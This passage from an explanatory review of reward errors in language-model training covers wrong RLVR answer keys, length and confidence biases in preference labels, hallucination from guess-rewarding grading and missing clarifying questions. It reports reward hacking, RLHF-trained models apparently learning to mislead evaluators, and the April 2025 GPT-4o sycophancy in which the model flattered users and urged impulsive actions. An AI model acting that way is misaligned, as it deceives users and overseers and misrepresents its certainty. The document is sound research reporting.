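Zhu and Kang attribute the damage to a loop of confirmation bias. The wrong keys came from the model's own answers, so it easily produces them again. Suppose six of the eight responses to the running question now give 36, two give the correct answer, 30, and the key is 36. The six wrong responses each get an advantage of +0.58, and the two right ones each get −1.73. After the update the model is more likely to answer 36, so the next group will probably contain even fewer correct responses.

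During training, the model earned an average reward 149% higher on the wrong keys than on the correct ones, and its outputs became less varied. The reward was higher partly because every wrong key was an answer the model already favoured. Still, the result shows that a rising reward is not evidence that the answer key is correct.

Training on random keys was worse still, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, although most random keys match no response and should therefore have no effect. One possible reason is that GRPO gives rare successes a large weight. Zhu and Kang used groups of 16 responses, and if only one response in a group matches a random key by luck, its advantage is 3.9.

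### Errors in a real training set

Experiments with invented errors don't show how much harm ordinary human mistakes do. To measure this, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions about a database with queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. The verifier runs both the model's query and the answer key's query, and rewards the model if the results match. If a question asks how many customers placed an order but the key's query counts orders, the verifier will reject a correct query whenever a customer has ordered more than once.

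One researcher proposed corrections to 600 sampled training examples and a second checked them. They repeated this until they agreed or a third researcher decided. In total, 372 of the examples (62%) were corrected. Zhu and Kang then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original version.

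The test questions came from a separate part of BIRD in which another team had corrected about a third of the examples, so errors in the test are unlikely to explain the difference. This experiment is better evidence about practice than the mathematics one, because the mistakes were real and the models were larger and came from several companies. But the training set was small, at 600 examples, and its error rate was very high, at 62%, so the results don't show what a few percent of wrong keys would do in a dataset of a hundred thousand problems.

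Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) repeats these findings, but Bridgewater sponsored the study and Kang is affiliated with the lab, so it adds no independent support.

### Why random flips do less harm

Zhu and Kang argue against Lv, Xie and colleagues that real verifiers don't flip rewards at random. A rule-based verifier compares every response with the same key, so it always scores the same answer the same way. With 40% random flips, a correct response earns the reward 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, so correct responses earn more on average over many attempts. With a wrong key, correct responses never earn the reward, however many the model writes.

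*Rate or Fate?* gives a formula for how much random error RLVR can tolerate. A right response earns the reward with probability 1 − FN, where FN is the false negative rate, and a wrong one earns it with probability FP, the false positive rate. The difference is

J = 1 − FN − FP

GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, σ, so right responses have an average advantage J/σ higher than wrong ones. Let p be the probability that the model answers a particular question wrongly. In the simplest version of the theory, with one right and one wrong way to answer, p changes at the rate

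dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls and the model improves. If J is zero, training has no direction, and if J is negative, the model gets worse. Flipping 40% of rewards gives a J of 0.2, so the theory agrees with Lv, Xie and colleagues that the model should still learn.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the unit tests' verdicts as correct, then flipped them at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs.

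| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of training changed where the theory predicts. False positives did somewhat more harm than false negatives at the same J. The theory also predicts that noise with a positive J only slows learning, and that the model eventually becomes as accurate as it would have with correct rewards. The runs don't test this because they ended after 1,410 steps, with the noisy models still behind.

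The formula also shows why a wrong key differs so much from a random flip. In the first group of eight, with a key of 36, the verifier rewards none of the correct responses and two of the three wrong ones, so J for this question is 0 − 2/3, or −0.67. The equation applies to one question at a time. Correct keys on other questions would make J positive only if it were averaged over the whole dataset, which GRPO doesn't do when it compares responses.

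### Correcting the rewards

Cai and colleagues start from the same two error rates and try to undo their effect. Their backward correction, which resembles the corrected loss for flipped preference labels, replaces each reward with

(reward − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, a reward of 1 is corrected to 1.29 and a reward of 0 to −0.14. Correct responses then earn an average reward of 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1, and wrong ones average 0. Both averages match those from a perfect verifier.

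Applying the correction before GRPO compares the responses has no effect, because the correction only rescales and shifts the rewards. GRPO removes both changes when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly as the advantages.

The forward correction from Cai and colleagues needs only the false negative rate (FN). It gives accepted responses a weight of FN and rejected ones a weight of FN − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. Correct responses get an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8, or 0, so on average training neither encourages nor discourages them. Wrong responses get an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8, or −0.7, so training discourages them. Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate by having a small language model recheck a sample of rejected responses.

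With a real rule-based verifier, this correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over uncorrected training, across four trained models. Simply overturning the verifier's rejections whenever the second model judged an answer correct lowered accuracy for three of the four trained models, perhaps because it let in false positives.

The forward correction helped much more in a test where errors depended on the format of the response. The false positive rate was 20%, and the false negative rate was 5% for some formats and 45% for others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 20.3%, fell to 17.6% with uncorrected training, and reached 31.9% with the forward correction. These errors were not purely random, but even in the formats with the higher false negative rate, more than half of correct responses earned the reward, and J was 0.35.

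Both corrections assume that the two error rates add up to less than 1. A wrong key breaks this assumption because the false negative rate on that question is already 1. Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction with half the mathematics keys wrong and gave it the true noise rate, but it did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO. Four other variants of GRPO, designed to make training more stable, did no better, and all five remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on correct keys. On BIRD, models trained with the forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than those trained on corrected data.

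These results don't contradict Cai and colleagues, whose method addresses verifiers that misjudge some responses, not answer keys that are wrong for a whole question. Zhu and Kang regard verifier errors as engineering problems that developers can often fix, and wrong keys as the more lasting problem.

### Letting the model overrule the key

Training on questions with correct keys may also improve a model's answers to questions with wrong keys. A model that learns to multiply from a thousand other problems will probably get better at the running question too, even if its key is 36. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this effect early in training. With half the keys wrong, the model's most common answer became more accurate at a similar pace on both halves of the data, and the questions with wrong keys fell behind only later.

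Yang and colleagues use this to repair keys during training. For each question, they track the model's most common answer. That answer replaces the key if a growing share of responses gives it and it has also been the most common answer over training so far. They tested the method on 800 mathematics questions with Qwen3-4B-Base, whose average accuracy on six benchmarks was 24.8% before training.

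They distinguish inactive wrong keys, which the model never produces, from active ones, which it does. In the example above, 42 is inactive and 36 is active. The table gives average accuracy in percent after training, with and without repair.

| Share of wrong keys | Inactive | Inactive, repaired | Active | Active, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
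| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Active wrong keys did more harm at every level, and at 90% they left the model worse than before training. This supports Zhu and Kang's view that the most damaging keys reward mistakes the model already makes. Repair helped in every row, but the repaired model did better with 50% active wrong keys than with 30%, so differences of about three points may be due to chance.

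The theory behind the method assumes that the model initially gives the correct answer more often than the wrong answer in the key, that progress on correctly keyed questions carries over to the others, and that the share of wrong keys stays below a threshold. When half the keys were active and wrong, over 90% of the answers the method selected were correct, so these assumptions held reasonably well there.

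Methods that trust the model's most common answer fail on the data that Shao and colleagues made and Zhu and Kang cleaned. Each wrong key in that data was the model's most common answer to begin with, so the two would match and the error would stay. Finding such errors takes a source of answers that doesn't share the model's mistakes, such as the stronger model and the human checks that Zhu and Kang used.

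## Why do preference labels favour long and confident answers?

An annotator who has a few minutes to compare two long answers to an open question often can't tell which is right. The annotator can see each answer's length, layout, fluency and apparent confidence, so these features influence the label. They are related to quality, because someone who knows a subject usually has more to say about it and hesitates less, but a model can produce them even when its answer is wrong. A reward model trained on such labels learns to score these features, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model to produce more of them.

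A slight preference in the labels can become a strong habit in the model. Suppose annotators compare equally good responses and choose the longer one 60% of the time. The correct reward gap is 0, but the reward model learns the same gap as with the hurried annotators, about 0.41 in favour of the longer response. The effect on the language model depends on β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training reaches its optimum, then

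new odds of a long response = old odds × e^(0.41/β)

If a model starts out writing long and short responses equally often, a β of 1 makes it write long ones 60% of the time, the same share as in the labels. A β of 0.1 raises that to 98%. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a β of 0.04, at which only about one response in 25,000 would be short. Real training stops well before this optimum but moves in the same direction, because reinforcement learning treats length as something to maximise rather than matching how often people prefer it.

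### How much of the improvement is length?

Singhal and colleagues measured the effect of length on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, annotators compared answers to open questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, with users' upvotes as labels. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both responses, with prompts designed to make one better than the other. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that already followed instructions.

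| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the label favours the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before RLHF, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| The same share with a heavier penalty | 15% | 57% | 19% |

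To separate length from other improvements, they sorted responses into groups 20 tokens wide by length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the groups. That estimate is shaky because few responses after training were as short as those before it. Tripling the penalty kept response lengths closer to those before training, so the 15% in the last row is probably a better estimate for WebGPT, and it still means that most of the gain came from length.

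WebGPT's labels favour length the least of the three, but its reward model's scores track length the most closely. Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason by tracking the gap between the rewards for the two responses in each pair during training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the reward model learned little from them. The pairs with large gaps were mostly those where length predicted the label, and when the reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually favoured the longer response. Length is easy to learn, so it can dominate the rewards even when it accounts for only a small part of the labels.

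"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close a response came to a target length. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the trained models' responses with the original model's. They preferred the responses of models trained with ordinary RLHF in 58% of comparisons on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. For models trained on length alone, the figures were 56%, 59% and 64%.

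The simulated annotators may favour length themselves, but this doesn't explain the whole result. When Singhal and colleagues had the original model write eight responses and kept the longest, the chosen responses won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although they were longer than those from the model trained for length. Training for length therefore changed more than the word count. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to lengthen its responses by being more descriptive.

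### Useful detail or padding?

That result also supports the objection that people may prefer longer answers because they are better. A running plan that covers rest days, shoes and warning signs of injury is longer than one that doesn't, and most beginners would be better off with it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) also found that quality ratings rose with length only until responses became repetitive.

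Comparing responses of similar length doesn't fully separate the effect of padding from that of useful detail. If a model learns in training to add a useful paragraph on injuries, its response moves into a longer group, and the method attributes the improvement to length. Length-controlled evaluation, such as the adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores mentioned earlier, has the same weakness. It estimates how often a model would win if its responses were as long as its opponent's, which removes the advantage of padding but also some of the credit for useful detail.

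Another approach is to balance the training data, so that the longer response wins as often as the shorter one at each difference in length. On Stack, RLHF with balanced data made the model's responses shorter than they were before RLHF, at 148 tokens on average. The simulated annotators preferred them to the 257-token responses from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time, so much of the extra length was unnecessary, at least to those judges.

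On WebGPT, balancing the data for length lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The annotators may have relied on length and little else, or the better answers may have contained more, in which case balancing removed evidence of their quality. Balancing also discards data, which could lower accuracy by itself. To tell these explanations apart, someone with enough time and knowledge would have to check whether the extra sentences were true and whether the user needed them. Users would still differ, since Zhang and colleagues found that length was among the most common causes of disagreement between annotators.

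These experiments used small models from 2023, so they show how a preference for length gets into a model but not how large the effect is in current systems.

### Confident wording

An assertive tone can hide factual mistakes from annotators. To test this, Hosking and colleagues had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to use a particular tone, such as cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers, who were instructed to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors. The researchers checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses in which each group found factual errors, excluding refusals.

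| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the assertive responses as the most accurate and the cautious ones as the least, the reverse of the researchers' ranking. The researchers found errors in 11 times as many assertive responses as the crowd workers did, but in fewer than twice as many cautious ones.

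Each of the five sets of instructions had about 60 responses, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three responses, too few to show that assertive responses contained more errors than ordinary ones. The cautious responses were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were studying and don't claim to be unbiased, but bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 2.2% to 24.6%.

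Preference labels give mistakes little weight even when annotators notice them. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowd workers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 responses and another group to rate the same responses for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A model trained on these ratings would therefore be penalised more for declining to answer than for answering wrongly. Quality ratings also correlated strongly with assertiveness (0.68), although this may be because better responses sound more assertive.

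#### A penalty for doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that annotators slightly preferred plain statements to expressions of either doubt or certainty. They searched four preference datasets, including WebGPT and Anthropic's public dataset, for phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "I'm certain". Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones, and expressions of certainty appeared in 2.95% of rejected responses and 2.72% of chosen ones.

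A plain statement still sounds confident to a reader, so a model can seem certain just by not expressing doubt. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, along with the opening words of an AI system's answer. Participants chose to rely on the answer about 90% of the time when it began with an expression of certainty, and about as often when it began with a plain statement. When it began with an expression of doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

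The differences in the labels are small, but a reward model trained on these datasets showed much larger ones. Zhou and colleagues had it score openings such as "I think it's" as responses to questions about capitals. Plain openings received an average reward of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and doubtful openings means that a judge would prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time. The model may have exaggerated an easy cue, as reward models in Singhal and colleagues' experiments did with length. But the openings contained no answer, unlike the responses it was trained on, so the scores may overstate how much it penalises doubt in a full response.

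The trained models changed as expected from these rewards. Among three related GPT-3 models, the base model and the one fine-tuned on example responses expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the one trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often. Llama 2 models showed a similar reversal. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the labels because the models also differed in other ways. All of the models date from 2023 or earlier.

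An annotator who can't check an answer has good reason to prefer a confident one. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to answer multiple-choice questions and state their certainty, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those that expressed doubt. But reinforcement learning can raise a model's reward by teaching it to omit "I'm not sure" without changing the answer. Readers can then no longer use the model's wording to tell a good answer from a guess.

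### Approval without correctness

If annotators judge by appearance, RLHF could make people approve of a model's answers more often without making the answers more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported this result for two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

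In one experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena users' votes. Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points, and the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

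Later work casts serious doubt on these increases. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. In their view, the bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't question the general argument that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

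Wen and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. But even before RLHF, people who were paid more for correct judgements accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs, so their judgements would be a poor basis for training labels.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

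The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

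OpenAI's tests before the release didn't reveal the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. The user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to win approval would likely do well on those measures, so the trial could not show whether the model deserved it.

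This episode is good evidence that approval can mislead a large developer with extensive testing, but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of how much each change contributed. The feedback also came from users rather than annotators, and users have more reason to reward a response that agrees with them.

### When grading rewards a guess

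Even perfect labels can teach a model to sound certain when it isn't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper traces such answers to two causes, neither of which requires an annotator to make a mistake.

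The first cause is pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that closely matches the statistics of its training text will make errors on such facts even if the text contains no errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would match the text very poorly.

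Post-training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but the usual grading discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore earns more on average than abstaining, even a random guess at a birthday, which is right about one time in 365. As a result, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure.

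RLVR applies the same rule during training. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a hard question. One is a lucky correct guess, six are wrong guesses and one is an honest "I don't know". With the GRPO formula given earlier, the correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven responses each get −0.38. Every label is correct, yet training discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer and strongly encourages the lucky guess.

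*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests for hallucination won't help much while developers compete on benchmarks like these, and that the existing benchmarks should stop penalising models for abstaining.

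Rewarding a model for abstaining can make it guess less. If abstaining earns *a* points, where *a* is between 0 and 1, guessing is worthwhile only when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than *a*. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes an extreme version, in which Qwen3-8B earned the full point for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. Before this training, the model rarely abstained on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and only 22.3% of its answers were correct. Afterwards, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions and was right on 40.2% of those it answered, or about 18 correct and 27 wrong answers per 100 questions. The total number of correct answers fell by less than 15%.

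A model that gets the full point for abstaining could earn the maximum reward by never answering, so this method relies on other parts of training to prevent that. A smaller reward for abstaining reduces the risk. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested different reward sizes and found that moderate ones substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

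## Why do models answer when they should ask?

When a model is unsure what a user meant, it can ask instead of guessing or admitting that it doesn't know. A user who requests a running plan, for example, may not say how fit they are or how far they want to run. A clarifying question such as "Have you run before?" takes a few seconds to answer and may prevent a plan that is far too hard. Language models seldom ask such questions. One proposed cause is that most preference labels are single-turn, meaning that annotators judge the next reply without seeing how the conversation continues.

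### How seldom models ask

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared GPT-3.5's replies with people's replies in the same conversations. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person comforted, taught or tried to persuade another. At each of that person's turns, GPT-3.5 wrote its own reply to the conversation so far. GPT-4 then marked which of the human and GPT-3.5 replies asked a clarifying question, asked a follow-up question or simply acknowledged what the other person had said.

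GPT-3.5 did these three things 77.5% less often than people, on average. Teachers asked a clarifying question in 3.8% of their turns, and GPT-3.5 did in 0.6%. People comforting someone asked one in 3.1% of turns, and GPT-3.5 never did. People rarely ask clarifying questions either, so the difficulty lies in choosing when to ask. When instructed to ask more, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its turns as a comforter, compared with 28% for people. However, its timing of clarifying questions was slightly worse than chance.

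*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar et al., 2025) examined real conversations with OpenAI's models from the WildChat and Bing Chat logs. The models asked a clarifying question in 2% of their turns, while users asked for or offered clarification in 6% of theirs. The claim that models clarify a third as often as humans comes from these figures. But in MultiWOZ, a dataset in which people played the assistant, they also asked in only 2% of turns. The comparison is rough because people bring different tasks to MultiWOZ and to a chatbot, but it gives no sign that models ask less often than a human in the same role.

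The logs show stronger evidence of a problem in the models' behavior when they didn't ask. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users reworded or corrected their requests in about 23% of turns when talking to a model and about 7% when talking to a person. In WildChat, the chance of a rewording or correction was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% after a turn that already contained one.

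Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues also built a test of 1,740 opening messages from the WildChat logs. Some call for a clarifying question, some for a follow-up question and some for neither. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% that random choices would score. They were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question and on about 2% of the others. The researchers chose the messages with a program that predicts whether a user will run into trouble, and some of the results are debatable. For example, the correct response to "What causes tailbone pain?" is supposed to be a clarifying question, although a list of common causes would be reasonable. The test is therefore good evidence that these models almost never asked, but weaker evidence of how often they should have.

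### Answers that come too early

A model that answers before it has enough information can also do worse later in the conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one example, the first message asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

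In over 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Putting all the pieces in a single message lowered scores by only about 5%, so the rewording of the instruction explains little of the loss.

On programming and mathematics problems, the average score was 30.9 out of 100 when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation's turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. On the other four tasks, the models usually attempted an answer straight away, which left too little variation in timing to study. The models chose their own timing, so other differences between the conversations may explain part of the gap.

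Another of Laban and Hayashi's experiments gives stronger evidence that early turns hurt performance. At the end of the conversation, the simulated user repeated every piece in one message and let the model try again. This raised GPT-4o's score on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces at the start of a new conversation. The earlier turns therefore lowered its score by about 14 points, even though the last message contained everything it needed. Laban and Hayashi suggest that models keep relying on assumptions from their first attempts. Even the correct programs were 27% longer in the split conversations than when the model received a complete instruction.

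The simulated user supplied the next piece of information whether or not the model asked for it, so these results measure the harm of answering early but not the benefit of asking a good question. Real users may never supply a missing detail unless asked.

#### Coding tasks

A wrong guess wastes more work when a model works alone for a long time before the user sees the result. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tests models in this setting with underspecified versions of the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Models struggled to tell incomplete instructions from complete ones. When they interacted with the user about incomplete instructions, their performance improved by up to 74% compared with working without interaction. Recognising that something was missing was therefore a large part of the problem.

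Newer tests cover larger tasks and more kinds of ambiguity. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) has models build whole software projects from scratch, where a missing requirement can affect the entire program's design. *ClarEval* (2026) starts with clear programming problems and makes them ambiguous by leaving out constraints or using vague terms. It also tells the model to ask whenever an instruction is ambiguous, so a good score is evidence that a model can ask when told to, not that it would ask by default.

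#### Models from 2026

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, July 2026) presents a test that measures both the benefits and the drawbacks of asking. Its main part has about 6,300 questions, each with several possible meanings, and a simulated user who has one meaning in mind. The model can ask up to five clarifying questions before it answers. It earns 1 point for finding the right meaning and loses points for the length of its replies and for questions that don't help.

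Ta and colleagues compare each model with a planning program that has access to the possible meanings and uses them to choose its questions. In the table's last column, 0 means the model did as well as the planner, 1 means it did no better than answering at once, and anything above 1 means it did worse than that.

| Model | Questions asked | Found the right meaning | Loss against the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
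| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.38 | 83.9% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.20 | 79.3% | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.06 | 73.2% | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.14 | 79.5% | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 0.00 | 39.1% | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 4.08 | 74.5% | 8.75 |

Most of the models asked about one question per conversation, far more than one would expect from the 2% of turns in the 2025 logs. But every request in this test is ambiguous, and a test built around clarification may draw more questions than ordinary use. The test doesn't measure whether these models would notice one ambiguous request among many clear ones.

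Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gained about 44% of what the planner gained by asking. K2-V2 almost never asked and was usually wrong. K2-Think V2 asked roughly four questions each time, found the right meaning less often than Gemini, and lost far more points for the length of its replies than it could earn for a right answer.

### Why a single-turn label can favour the answer

Suppose a request has three possible readings, held by 50%, 30% and 20% of the users who send it. If the model answers the most common reading at once, it serves 50 users in 100. If it first asks which reading the user means, it serves 90, and the other 10 misunderstand the question or still get a wrong answer. If we deduct 10 points for the time the question takes from every user, asking scores 80, compared with 50 for answering at once.

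In single-turn labeling, an annotator compares a complete answer with a clarifying question. Suppose annotators hold the three readings in the same proportions as users, and each judges strictly by their own. Half will prefer the answer because it fits their reading, and the other half will prefer the question. A reward model trained on these labels learns to score the two replies equally, although asking is better by 30 points.

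The split will probably be less even than that, because annotators often judge requests that other people wrote. An annotator who first read the request differently may still accept the answer's interpretation as reasonable. If two in five of the annotators with a less common reading do so, 70% of the labels will favour the answer. The reward model then learns a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of answering. By the formula given earlier for length, with a β of 0.1, a model that began by asking half the time would ask about once in 4,800 replies if training reached its optimum.

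Each of these annotators has correctly reported which reply looks better at that moment, so hiring more of them or checking their work wouldn't change the result.

When a request is clear, a single-turn label usually gives the right result. If 95% of users mean the same thing, answering at once serves 95 in 100. Even a question that led to the right answer for everybody would be worth only 90 after its cost. In general, asking is worthwhile only if

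share served after asking − cost of asking > share served by answering at once

If 90% of users get the answer they need after a clarifying question, and asking carries a penalty of 10 points, asking scores higher than answering directly only when fewer than 80% of users intend the most common reading.

Clear requests may well dominate preference data. InstructGPT's annotators, for instance, skipped prompts whose task was very unclear. A reward model could therefore learn from mostly correct labels to give clarifying questions low scores, even for unclear requests, where they are appropriate.

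A model can also avoid the choice by answering all three readings in one reply. This may be best for a short factual question, because skipping two unwanted sentences takes the user less effort than replying to a question. It is much less useful when each reading needs a long program or a complete running plan. Annotators who judge only a single turn may also prefer these replies to questions, as the AI judge did in the earlier study of divided annotators.

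#### Questions in preference data

Existing preference data shows some of the expected pattern. Shaikh and colleagues searched UltraFeedback, whose preference labels are synthetic, and found a question in 13.8% of preferred responses and 18.4% of rejected ones. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on example responses, trained it on UltraFeedback with DPO, and saved ten versions along the way. The longer DPO continued, the less closely the model matched people in when it asked a question or acknowledged what the other person had said.

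However, the model did not ask clarifying questions less often after DPO. They appeared in 0.5% of its turns before DPO and 0.9% afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. Its follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0%. The search of the dataset also counted all questions, not only clarifying ones. These results link preference training to worse timing, but they aren't direct evidence that it stops a model from asking what the user meant.

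### Labels that depend on the final answer

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that single-turn labels cause models to respond to a single assumed reading of an ambiguous request. They propose double-turn labels instead, which depend on the answer the user receives after replying to the clarifying question.

The method starts with factual questions to which annotators gave different correct answers. Each answer represents what one simulated user wants. One language model writes six clarifying questions, and another writes one direct answer. A model then plays each user and replies to every clarifying question. Another model reads the original question, the clarifying question and the reply, and gives a final answer.

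A clarifying question's score is the share of simulated users who receive the answer they wanted, and a direct answer's score is the share who wanted that answer. The higher-scoring response becomes the preferred one in a pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs. In the constructed case, the question would score 0.9 and the direct answer 0.5, so the question would be the preferred response.

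If the scores are equal, the direct answer gets the preferred label, which discourages questions that achieve nothing. The method has no other penalty for asking. A question that raised the share of satisfied users from 50% to 51% would still win, although it should lose if asking warrants a 10-point penalty.

#### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested three base models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, on the 1,960 questions in the AmbigQA test set. A single answer exists for 788 questions, and the other 1,172 are ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each. The table gives F1 scores, which are high only when a model finds most of the accepted answers and gives few wrong ones.

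| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers, trained on examples | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
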